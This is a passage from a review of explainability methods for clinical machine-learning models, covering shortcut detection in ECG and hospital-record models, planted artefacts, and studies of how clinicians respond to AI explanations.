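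The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 reflects both the score's reliance on doctors' orders and the smaller amount of data available at an earlier cut-off. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignores orders and uses vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 with the earlier cut-off. If having less data also lowered the Epic score's AUROC by 0.09, the remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much the orders contributed.

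Using each patient's highest score may also exaggerate the fall. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while the other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the whole stay counts for the other patients, they have many more chances to reach a high score, which could push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the score has some predictive value.

A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. Alerts might help by speeding up care that staff are already considering, so such benefits would not show that the score detects sepsis before doctors do.

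A faithful explanation might not have exposed this problem. If a recent antibiotic order were among the main reasons for a high score, most doctors would find that sensible, since patients with sepsis need antibiotics. But the order's timing makes it useless as a warning. Kamran and colleagues discovered this by moving a cut-off, without explaining any prediction.

### Searching through many explanations

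An auditor can ask whether each named column in a sepsis patient's record reflects a doctor's suspicion. A raw ECG or EEG has no such labels, so auditors usually search for shortcuts in a network that reads raw data by comparing its explanations across many recordings.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar attribution maps on the assumption that they come from the same strategy. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. A network can likewise get good test results by a poor strategy that standard performance figures may not reveal. SpRAy showed, for example, that one image classifier used photographers' watermarks to recognise horses.

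Pahde and colleagues extend the search into a cycle that also corrects the network:

1. The analyst computes an attribution map for every recording with one diagnosis. Mixing diagnoses could produce clusters that simply match the diagnoses.
2. Software measures how much each pair of maps differs and plots the recordings so that similar ones lie close together.
3. An expert inspects the recordings in any odd cluster and decides whether they share an artefact or a rare but valid sign of disease.
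4. The analyst trains a linear classifier to separate recordings with the artefact from those without it, using the network's internal activations a(x). As in a concept test, this gives a direction h. Every other recording x then gets a score, s = h · a(x), and the expert checks the highest-scoring ones for artefacts that the first search missed.
5. The analyst changes the network so that it responds less to h, then measures its performance on clean recordings and on recordings with the artefact added.

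The fourth step lets an expert find many affected recordings from a few examples. For real pacemakers in chest X-rays, the scores separated images with a device from those without at an AUROC of 0.98. Some of the highest-scoring images contained pacemakers that the original annotators had missed. The choice of layer matters, since an early layer of the same network gave an AUROC of only 0.70.

The original version of SpRAy compares maps point by point, which suits artefacts that always appear in the same place. If a burst of noise fills the first second of one ECG and the fourth second of another, the two maps have almost no highlighted points in common, even if the network uses the noise the same way in both. Pahde and colleagues therefore also compare how much each of the network's internal features contributes to the prediction, regardless of when the feature occurs.

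### A planted artefact in ECGs

Pahde and colleagues tested the cycle on ECGs by planting a shortcut in PTB-XL. They replaced the first second of lead II with a constant high value in half of the recordings labelled with left ventricular hypertrophy, then trained a convolutional network to detect 23 conditions.

The network learned the shortcut. When the artefact was added to test recordings from all classes, the network wrongly diagnosed hypertrophy in 43% of patients who did not have it, compared with almost none on clean recordings. Yet its overall accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, as expected if accuracy is averaged over all 23 conditions, since 0.43 / 23 is about 0.02.

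The search for odd clusters nearly missed the artefact because it was so common. The affected recordings formed a cluster, but it contained half of the hypertrophy recordings, so it didn't look unusual. Grouping the network's internal features instead of the recordings worked better and revealed a few features that responded to the artefact. Another method, which summarises the network's typical strategies for a diagnosis, found a strategy that covered half of the test recordings, the same share that contained the artefact.

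These results show that the shortcut left a detectable trace. They are weaker evidence that an auditor would have found it, because Pahde and colleagues knew what they had planted. A flat line lasting a full second is also much easier to recognise than a change in filter settings.

They then tried several ways to remove the shortcut. One method, RRR, continues the training with a penalty for responding to the affected second. Another, RR-ClArC, penalises responses along the artefact direction h. P-ClArC needs no further training, and instead subtracts the artefact from the activations:

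a′(x) = a(x) − λ(x)h

Here λ(x) sets how much to subtract, for example enough to bring the activation along h down to the average for clean recordings.

| Network | False diagnoses of hypertrophy with the artefact added | Share of attribution on the affected second |
|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 43% | 48% |
| RRR | 32% | 57% |
| RR-ClArC | 9% | 26% |
| P-ClArC | 2% | 28% |

Accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 0.96 in every case. The explanations were a poor guide to whether the correction had worked. RRR reduced false diagnoses even though the attribution on the affected second rose. A concept test for the artefact gave a slightly worse result after the two most successful corrections than before them, so an auditor who relied on it would have concluded that nothing had helped. False diagnoses are the better measure because they directly reflect the artefact's effect on the output.

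Removing a shortcut can also damage a network. In one network for skin images, P-ClArC cut the accuracy on clean images from 0.85 to 0.42. This can happen when the artefact direction also carries valid information. Pacemaker spikes might cause the same problem, because the beats they trigger often have an unusually wide QRS complex.

### Would an auditor notice the shortcut?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't already suspect a shortcut. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag or a striped pattern to the images of one class, or blurred the background.

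To check whether a network had learned to use a mark as a shortcut for a class, the researchers added the mark to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network defective if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the marked class, and sound if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every mark they tested. They could then compare explanations from networks already known to be defective or sound.

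The maps of the defective bone-age network had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 (where 1 means identical) to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. An auditor who suspected the tag and looked at tagged images could therefore confirm the suspicion. The methods were much less reliable for the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

However, the sound network's maps for tagged images also had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map, although the network did not rely on the tag. A highlighted artefact is therefore a reason to test for a shortcut, but it does not prove that the network uses one.

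On images without the tag, there was no artefact to highlight. The maps of the sound and defective networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert an auditor. Their conclusion is less clear for the three methods with lower values, because their own rule of thumb treats values between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity. But Arends and colleagues found that equally good ECG networks can also produce quite different maps, so an auditor cannot infer from a difference alone that one network is defective. An auditor also usually has no sound network for comparison.

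In a second experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend using a network that classifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to two groups and warned only one about possible shortcuts.

Participants who weren't warned gave a defective network a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions, and 3 if they also saw an explanation of any of the three types tested. The explanations made them more hesitant, but not enough to reject the network. Among participants who were warned, only those who saw concept test results rejected it, with a median rating of 2. The participants were judging dog pictures, so the study can't show whether clinicians would notice a biased medical model.

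Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to time series. Shortcuts may be harder to detect in signals because a filter setting slightly changes the whole recording, which makes it more like the blurred background than the visible hospital tag. Even when a map highlights the right part of an ECG, it doesn't show whether the network is responding to the wave's shape or to the filter's effect on it. But software can measure the frequencies in a signal and reproduce many filter effects, so an auditor who already suspects a filter effect can test for it fairly easily.

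The experiment also differs from SpRAy in that the maps were not clustered before they were judged. Clustering could alert an unsuspecting auditor to a group of tagged images, but only if the auditor's data contain the artefact. A hospital that audits a product on its own recordings may never see an artefact that occurred only where the developer collected the training data.

### A reply from explanations that people can't read

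In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than the earlier experiment suggests. They replaced the human inspector with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the explained network relies on a shortcut.

For each artefact, the experiment used 100 networks trained with the shortcut and 100 trained without it. The classifier learned from the explanations of 140 of these networks and then judged explanations from the other 60. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right for 80% of heatmaps when the artefact was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise. It also did better than guessing on images without the artefact, so explanations of these images can also contain traces of the shortcut.

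They also criticise the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a toy example, they compared ideal heatmaps, which clearly reveal a shortcut, with heatmaps of pure noise. The measure is supposed to show whether defective and sound networks produce different explanations, but it gave the ideal maps (0.991) and the noise (0.996) nearly the same score. The classifier's accuracy clearly differed between the two, at 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the noise.

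This is a good reason to distrust the similarity scores, but it doesn't solve the auditor's problem. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often can't see the information their classifier used. The classifier could use it because it had learned from many networks with the same known artefact. An auditor has only one network and doesn't know which artefact to put in the training set.

### Checks that need no explanation

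Testing a network at another hospital can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified. If the network relies on one hospital's ECG machine, its performance should fall where the machines are different. A fall could also have other causes, such as a different mix of patients, so someone still has to investigate it. A good result doesn't prove the network is safe, because the same shortcut may work at both hospitals. Doctors everywhere order tests when they suspect sepsis, and other hospitals also reported strong results for the Epic score when they counted predictions from the whole stay.

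Testing subgroups separately can reveal more. In the example with two ECG machines, the network that recognises only the machine has an AUROC of 0.74 on all patients but 0.5 on the patients of either machine, because it gives the same score to everyone examined with the same machine. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the network uses hum, filtering or something else. But the hospital must have recorded which machine it used for each patient, and each group must contain enough patients with the disease.

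An auditor can also alter recordings and see whether the output changes. For an ECG network, the auditor could add hum, apply the filters of common machines or insert pacemaker spikes. For a hospital record, they could hide doctors' orders or move the cut-off, as Kamran and colleagues did. If the altered recordings resemble real ones, a change in output is the most direct evidence that the network relies on the altered feature. However, this method tests only artefacts that somebody has thought of.

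Explanations can contribute most to an audit when nobody suspects the shortcut. A cluster of unusual maps may suggest an artefact nobody had listed, and the auditor can then add it to clean recordings and measure its effect. If the output doesn't change, the auditor has lost some time. If the auditor skips the test, a misleading map could lead a hospital to reject a sound network or accept a correction that did not work.

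### The faithfulness that an audit needs

An audit must describe the network that the hospital will use, including its filters and alarm threshold. Any correction changes the network, so it needs a new search, because suppressing one shortcut may leave others in place or damage valid features.

The explanations must also cover the range of patients and machines the network will be used with. If a shortcut affects 1% of recordings, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and an auditor needs about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. Even then, a few affected recordings may not form a noticeable cluster. Sampling more heavily from rare machines, wards and patient groups would help, as would access to the developer's training data.

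In an audit, missing a dependency is usually worse than reporting a false one. A further experiment can rule out a feature that an explanation wrongly highlights, but nobody will test a feature that the explanation omits. In Markus and colleagues' terms, auditors can tolerate some unsoundness but need as much completeness as they can get. Attribution maps suit audits poorly because they are never complete.

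An explanation is most dangerous when it is convincing and correct but incomplete, because an auditor who sees it may stop looking. For example, a set of maps may highlight the features a textbook describes but fail to show that the network also relies on the hum of one machine. No current method can rule out such a dependency, so a hospital has good reason to approve a network only for the machines and patient groups on which it has been tested, and to repeat the tests when a machine's settings change.

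## What clinicians do when shown an explanation

A clinician may have half a minute to read an EEG recording. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo et al., 2024) tested whether a model with built-in explanations helps in that time. Eight readers each labelled 100 EEGs from intensive-care patients twice. Their average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it.

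The readers had to recognise patterns that can injure the brain if they persist. They classified each EEG as a seizure, periodic discharges (sharp waves that repeat at regular intervals), rhythmic delta activity (slow, even waves) or something else. They also had to label periodic discharges and rhythmic delta activity as one-sided or general, which makes six categories. Specialists find this hard too. The model learned from the labels of 124 people, and pairs of them agreed on only 52% of recordings on average, so the majority vote served as the correct answer.

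### How the model compares one EEG with another

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes the comparison in detail. A network turns each ten-second piece of a 50-second EEG into 255 numbers, or 1,275 for the whole recording. The model also stores 1,275 numbers for each of its 45 prototypes. Thirty prototypes each represent one pattern, with five for each of the six patterns. The other 15 represent mixtures, one for each pair of patterns, because many real EEGs fall between two patterns, such as a seizure and periodic discharges. During training, the model replaces each prototype with the closest real EEG that at least 20 experts had labelled, so it can always show an actual recording.

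The model treats two recordings as similar if their lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. If θⱼ is the angle between the list for the new EEG and the list for prototype j, the score of pattern c is, up to a constant factor,

score(c) = Σⱼ cos θⱼ × w(j, c)

The weight w(j, c) starts at 1 if the prototype represents pattern c and at −1 otherwise, and training then adjusts it. The model converts the six scores into probabilities. In one example from the team's software, the three closest prototypes have similarities of 0.911, 0.900 and 0.760 and weights of 0.430, 0.371 and 0.548. Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives the amounts they add to the predicted pattern's score, which are 0.392, 0.334 and 0.417.

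The explanation is faithful to the model's last step, which computes the prediction from these products. Barnett and colleagues call it perfectly faithful for this reason, but an ordinary deep network produces the 1,275 numbers, and the display doesn't show what they measure. A reader who sees two EEGs side by side can't tell whether the network matched the height of the waves, their spacing or an artefact in both recordings. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians have to infer this. A matching prototype therefore leaves clinicians with much the same doubt as a highlighted T wave on an ECG.

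The design did not reduce accuracy. The model's average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the uninterpretable network that supplied its starting weights.

### What the eight readers saw

Barnett and colleagues invited 13 people, and eight finished both rounds. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, but no EEG experts. Each reader labelled the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. Three had the model's help in the first round and five in the second. With the model, a reader saw the new EEG, one similar prototype and a bar chart of the model's probabilities for the six patterns.

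All eight did better with the model, by 11 to 39 percentage points. On average, they recognised 45% of seizures on their own and 65% with its help. They also took longer with the model, 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

However, no reader saw the bar chart without the prototype, so the experiment shows that the whole package helped, but not whether the explanation did. Someone who ignored the prototype and always picked the tallest bar would have scored as well as the model. Agreement between readers rose from 47% to 62%, but it would also rise if they all copied the same chart. The readers' feedback also hints that they relied on the chart. One found it "useful to have the probabilities", while another thought the AI struggled most with finding comparable EEGs.

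The readers' scores show little sign that the prototypes taught them anything lasting, although all seven who filled in the survey felt that the round with the model had improved their ability. The three who had the model first averaged 49% in their later round without it, compared with 46% for the five who had not yet seen it. Three readers are too few for a strong test, and these three may have been worse to begin with.

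Barnett and colleagues used EEGs on which the experts largely agreed, which probably made the model look more useful than it would be on a ward. This choice gave the test reliable correct answers to score against, but it left out many of the ambiguous recordings for which a nurse or junior doctor would most want a second opinion.

The same research group has since tried to make the comparisons more convincing. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that detects the brief abnormal discharges that indicate epilepsy. It compares EEGs channel by channel, using simple statistics of the signal alongside the network's features, and retrieves several similar recordings from the training data instead of one from a small fixed set. Four neurologists rated its explanations higher than those of existing methods, but one of the paper's peer reviewers pointed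 out that the ratings were still quite low. The ratings also don't measure whether the neurologists would find more discharges with these explanations.

### Four outcomes that studies mix

Researchers often say that an explanation "helped" clinicians, but they measure different outcomes. Stated trust is how much clinicians say they trust a model in an interview or questionnaire. Understanding is whether they can correctly describe or predict its behaviour. Reliance is how far their decisions follow its advice, and decision accuracy is how often those decisions are right.

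Accuracy and reliance are easy to confuse because a good model raises the accuracy of anyone who follows it. Suppose the model is right in a share c of cases. If clinicians decide correctly in a share f of the cases where it is right and a share r of the cases where it is wrong, their accuracy is

accuracy = c × f + (1 − c) × r

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and clinicians who see only its prediction are right in 90% of the cases it gets right (f = 0.90) and 40% of the cases it gets wrong (r = 0.40). Their accuracy is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. An explanation that is persuasive whether or not the model is right might raise f to 0.98 and lower r to 0.10. Accuracy is then 0.784 + 0.02 = 0.804, which is almost unchanged, but clinicians avoid only one in ten of the model's errors instead of four in ten. If the model moves to a hospital where it is right only 60% of the time, and f and r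 stay the same, clinicians' accuracy is 0.70 with the prediction alone and 0.63 with the persuasive explanation.

A study can therefore separate these effects only if one group sees the prediction alone and the model is wrong in enough cases. Jabbour and colleagues used deliberately biased models to produce such cases for chest X-rays.

### Advice with and without a reason

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) included the comparison missing from the EEG experiment. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients shown on a computer screen. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's suggestion with a simple chart of the patient features that most influenced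 it.

The AI's suggestions shifted the doctors' doses significantly, but adding the explanation did not shift them any further. Doctors who said they found the explanation useful were no more likely to have changed their prescriptions because of it. This is good evidence against using questionnaires as a substitute for measuring behaviour.

The experiment measures reliance rather than accuracy, because nobody knows the correct dose for these patients. The result could mean that the doctors ignored the chart, or that the chart made them follow some suggestions more closely and others less, and the two effects cancelled out in the average. The second would be desirable if the doctors had become better at rejecting bad advice, but testing that requires cases with a known right answer.

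In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use an AI that recommends sepsis treatment. Explanations generally increased their confidence in the AI. Some clinicians ignored its advice and some trusted it, but many accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers call negotiation. A doctor might give the suggested fluids but wait an hour before starting the suggested drug. A study that records only whether clinicians followed the advice would misclassify this doctor.

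The most striking result for live monitoring comes from an older study, *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg et al., 2018), which describes a system that warns anaesthetists of low blood oxygen and shows the factors that raise the patient's risk. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that the system could help anaesthetists anticipate 30% of these episodes, up from 15%. But the anaesthetists again received the risk and the reasons together. The model had learned from more than 50,000 operations, so the risk estimate alone might have helped nearly as much.

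### More confidence without clearly better decisions

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) measured several outcomes in the same clinicians. Their system, AICare, uses laboratory results from months of visits to predict death within a year for dialysis patients and premature birth for women expecting more than one baby. It plots the patient's risk over time and ranks the laboratory values by their importance to the prediction. A language model writes a short summary with advice, and another view compares the patient with others.

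Sixteen clinicians in China each assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain table of the same data. The researchers deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong.

| Outcome | Plain table | AICare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own assessment, from 1 to 5 (16 clinicians) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Mental workload, from 0 to 100 (16 clinicians) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
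| Seconds per patient (12 clinicians) | 113 | 118 | 0.774 |
| Correct assessments (8 clinicians) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AICare had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the experiment showed that clinicians became more confident and found the work easier, but it did not show that they made better decisions.

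The accuracy figures come from very few decisions. Eight clinicians each assessed five patients per condition, so the rise from 62.5% to 72.5% is a rise from 25 correct answers out of 40 to 29. The five senior clinicians went from 14 to 20 correct out of 25, and the three juniors went from 11 to 9 out of 15. None of these differences is statistically significant. The model was right for eight of the ten patients, so clinicians who copied it would have slightly outperformed the average clinician who used it. The answer key may also contain errors, because one table in the paper lists five deaths among the ten patients, while the model's reported performance implies three.

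A rise in confidence is good only if the decisions are accurate enough to justify it, and the juniors are the main concern. Average confidence across all seven juniors rose from 3.00 to 3.69, while the three whose accuracy could be measured became slightly less accurate. These groups are too small to establish overconfidence, but a larger study should look for it.

As with the EEG model, no group was shown the risk without the explanation. The conditions also differed in how they displayed the data, with interactive charts in one and a static table in the other. A falling haemoglobin level is easier to see on a curve than in columns of numbers, with or without an AI, so the lower workload may come largely from plotting the data.

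In screen recordings of 12 clinicians using the explanations, the nine seniors inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the three juniors, and moved more often between the patient's history and current values. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as seniors challenging the model's logic while juniors used it to structure their thinking, which fits what several clinicians said in interviews. But clinicians may also inspect a curve more often because it is hard to read, and some participants complained that the chart was messy when it showed several values at once.

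The clearest finding from the interviews is that clinicians accepted or rejected an explanation according to whether it agreed with what they knew. One doctor usually watched albumin and potassium, and when AICare emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone, she said this had opened up her thinking. Another lost trust when the model prioritised cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a setting where she thought it made no sense. Both were judging plausibility. The second doctor had no way to tell whether the network really relied on cystatin C. If it did, the explanation was faithful and she was right to distrust the network. If it didn't, a bad explanation had led her to distrust a prediction that might have been sound.

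Other errors were easier to catch. The language model's summary once flagged a digestive disease for a patient whose record had a zero in that field, and a chief physician noticed because the value was on the screen. Clinicians can check statements about a patient against the record, but they have no such reference for a claim that albumin contributed a certain percentage to the risk.

### Trust that any explanation can earn

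Studies often ask clinicians to rate explanations because ratings are easy to collect. In a 2024 study by Riek and colleagues, clinicians gave saliency maps over ECGs an average of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3, which is slight approval. Even a higher rating would not mean much more, because Storås and colleagues had already found that expert ratings of ECG heatmaps can differ considerably from the results of a test of what the network uses.

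*INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) gives a small but clear example of trust and understanding diverging. Its method explains a forecasting model globally by choosing a handful of episodes that show how the model behaves. It scores every stretch of the data for how steep the trend is, how far the values leave the normal range and how abruptly they change. It then picks high-scoring stretches that differ in shape, even after allowing for shifts in timing. For each episode, a clinician sees the real signal and the model's forecast together.

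The researchers showed three intensive-care clinicians a model that predicts heart rate. Each clinician saw one set of episodes chosen by INSIGHTS, one chosen by an older method called ProtoDash and one chosen at random. The clinicians described the model as good and trustworthy after every set, including the random one, even though they found most of the random episodes useless.

The clinicians' observations about the model depended on which set of episodes they saw. They made almost none with the random episodes. With ProtoDash, they described the model as conservative and commented on how it handled trends. With INSIGHTS, they also discussed how the model responded to oscillations and sudden events, and one noticed that it seemed to depend mostly on the last three measurements. This was correct, because the designers had included a parameter that gives older measurements less weight. Clinicians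 who saw INSIGHTS after another set learned a good deal more from it, while the one who saw it first learned nothing further from the other sets.

All three sets would have scored equally well on a questionnaire about trust. Three interviews are too few to establish how much understanding differed, and the researchers who designed INSIGHTS also summarised the notes. They ran a larger test of understanding, but with stock prices, in which 103 people studied six examples and then picked the model's forecast from three candidates. Those who had seen INSIGHTS examples were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for those who had seen ProtoDash examples, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The same task would work with nurses and heart rates, and unlike a trust rating, it has a correct answer.

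The clinicians told Eini Porat and colleagues that, even with a good overview of the model, they could not fully understand a prediction for an individual patient without knowing which measurements had influenced it.

### Where to look instead of why

Clinicians don't always want to know how a network reached its answer. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian development team for 18 months as it introduced a model that estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Cerebral palsy is a movement disorder that begins in early life. As with a heart tracing, it is hard for the specialist to find the few seconds that matter in a longer recording.

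The team first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but got no useful answers. It then showed them only the model's predictions for real infants, always after they had decided on further treatment. For the first infant, the model predicted a risk of 1% and the clinicians agreed, so nobody asked for an explanation. For the second, it also predicted 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. A specialist asked whether she could see what in the video the prediction was based on, so she could compare it with her own reasoning.

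The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement. One clinician replayed ten seconds of video and pointed at the screen until her colleagues saw what she had seen, though she barely described it in words. This gave the developers the idea of graphing the model's prediction for every five-second window of the video. For the third infant, whose overall risk was 8%, the graph rose near the end. The specialist replayed the last 30 seconds, found a clenched fist, and explained that this can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing on its own.

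For the eighth infant, the model gave a risk of 76%, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. The specialist first asked herself what she had missed. She watched the video again and did another standard assessment of the baby's movements, on which the baby did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

Each point on the graph is one of the model's own predictions, so the graph can't misrepresent the network in the way an attribution map can. But it doesn't show the network's reasons. The clinician can see from the graph where to look, and she supplies the reason from her own expertise. This is close to what the computer scientist Tim Miller calls evaluative AI, which provides evidence for and against several possibilities instead of justifying one answer, although this system still gives an overall risk.

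The team concluded that the graph served the clinicians better than methods such as SHAP or GradCAM would have. That is plausible, but the team based this on its experience, not on a comparison in which clinicians used both. The study included three clinicians and nine infants, and clinicians usually can't make a confident diagnosis until a child is between one and two years old. So the study shows how clinicians used the graph, but not whether it made them more accurate.

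Another risk of this kind of explanation is that people who are told a stretch of video is suspicious may then find something suspicious in it. The specialist identified the clenched fist herself, after seeing the peak in the graph and looking at that part of the video. To measure this effect, researchers could show clinicians some graphs with the peaks in random places and count how often they still find a sign that seems to justify the peak.

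The developers had assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations because they themselves did. They felt responsible for the model's safety and needed to know which patterns it had learned. Sporsem and colleagues describe the assumption as a misreading of the users, but the developers did need to audit the model, and a graph of predictions is not enough for that. If the model had learned to recognise the camera used at one hospital, the clinicians could have replayed the flagged seconds many times without noticing.

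### What these experiments miss

In the position paper *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), Sivaraman and colleagues argue that researchers have come to measure the wrong things, namely trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. They accept that these measures make sense in some simple situations. But a system can do well on all of them without benefiting patients, and clinicians can get value from a system in ways these measures miss. The paper proposes studying clinicians in realistic settings and measuring the kinds of value that matter in their field.

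For the eighth infant, the model's advice led to a second look, a further examination and closer follow-up, although the clinicians kept their original assessment. A standard analysis would count this as rejecting the advice, because measures of reliance do not capture a prediction that changes what a doctor does next without changing the diagnosis.

In the EEG experiment, the model only has to name the pattern correctly. The clinician also has to decide whether to give a drug, how strong it should be and whether to wake a neurologist. An accuracy of 71% would help patients if it led to earlier treatment of real seizures, but could harm them if it led to sedation for harmless patterns. Similarly, a kidney specialist already knows that a dialysis patient may die within a year and needs to know what to change. One obstetrician who used AICare found its written advice poorly suited to practice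 and would have preferred explicit risks at particular weeks of pregnancy.

Clinicians also suggested uses the researchers had not planned to test. A nurse described AICare as a small alarm bell that could help her talk to patients at follow-up visits. Two of the clinicians who saw the INSIGHTS episodes thought a similar selection could help staff hand over patients at the end of a shift. Neither use involves accepting or rejecting a prediction, so a study of reliance would not show whether it works.

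Reliance still matters despite this criticism. A clinician who values a tool and finds new uses for it may also be following its mistakes, and watching satisfied users on a ward won't reveal that. Measuring reliance still requires cases with known answers, some wrong predictions and a group that sees no explanation. A realistic study can add evidence of the consequences for patients. In the cerebral palsy project, for instance, the children's eventual diagnoses could show whether the extra examinations prompted by the graph went to the infants who needed them.

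## Must an explanation shown to a clinician be faithful?

Many researchers hope that explanations will help clinicians catch a model's errors. The usual argument has three steps:

1. The explanation shows the model's reasons for a prediction.
2. The clinician can judge whether those reasons are good.
3. The clinician will therefore reject the predictions that are wrong.

If this is how explanations help, they have to be faithful, because judging reasons the model didn't have reveals nothing about its prediction.

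The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if the first two steps hold, because whether a model's reason is good doesn't settle whether its prediction is correct. Suppose a network raises 100 alarms for heart attacks, of which 20 are false. A raised ST segment that turned out to be harmless triggered 15 of the false alarms, and an artefact triggered the other five. The artefact also triggered 10 of the 80 correct alarms. A clinician who sees the true reasons and rejects every alarm based on the artefact avoids five errors but dismisses ten real heart attacks. A bad reason doesn't show that the patient is well, but it does justify setting the prediction aside and reading the tracing afresh.

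### When the explanation is part of the computation

After testing 12 attribution methods on ECGs, Arends and colleagues advised caution in high-stakes settings and named models that are interpretable by design as one alternative. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had argued for such models in 2019. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, her side of the debate would allow only models like short rule lists and simple linear regressions in high-risk settings such as healthcare. The clinician would then see the actual rule that produced the prediction. But many real problems are too complex for models this simple, and reading thousands of raw voltages is probably one of them.

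*No silver bullet* argues that even interpretable models need explaining. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether the patient is over 60 and then, on both branches, whether the QRS complex is wide. For a 70-year-old with a wide QRS complex, the path through the tree is "over 60 and wide QRS, therefore bundle branch block". This is exactly what the model computed, but age made no difference, since a 50-year-old with the same tracing would get the same diagnosis. A doctor who reads the path as a list of reasons would wrongly conclude that the model relies on age.

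Prototype networks have a similar problem. Barnett and colleagues' model displays a matching EEG but doesn't show which shared property produced the match, so the explanation can be faithful and still mislead a neurologist who assumes that the brain waves are alike. Developers could reduce the ambiguity by changing one property of the new recording at a time, such as an artefact or the spacing of the waves, and showing which change lowers the similarity.

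### Misleading rules that match the model's outputs

Two experiments bear directly on the error-catching argument, although neither used time series. One concerned bail decisions and the other chest X-rays.

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) studies explanations that imitate a model with simple rules, and proves that such rules can agree with the model every time and still be misleading, because one feature can stand in for another. Suppose a hospital uses one ECG machine for all patients with chest pain and another for everyone else, and a network raises an alarm whenever it recognises the first machine. The rule "alarm if the patient has chest pain" then matches the network perfectly. A doctor would approve of the rule, even though the network doesn't use chest pain.

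To test the effect on people, the researchers used a model that predicts whether a defendant will flee or reoffend if released on bail. They asked 47 law students which features such a model should and should not use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not the two features the students most often wanted, along with three sets of rules that agreed with the model in 97% to 99% of cases. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

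| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself, which uses race and gender | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the wanted features | 10% |
| Rules with neither | 70% |
| Rules with the wanted features only | 88% |

There were only about ten students in each group, but the differences were very large. The students judged the rules sensibly but reached the wrong conclusion because the rules didn't show the model's reasons. A warning that the rules showed only correlations did not prevent this. When six other students could query the model's behaviour interactively, for example by asking how it treated different races, only one trusted it. That is encouraging, but six people are too few to show that interactive explanations solve the problem.

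The researchers designed these rules to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary explanations mislead. It also measured trust in a model as a whole, while a clinician has to accept or reject individual predictions.

### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested single predictions in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of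 the clinicians also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

| Clinicians' accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

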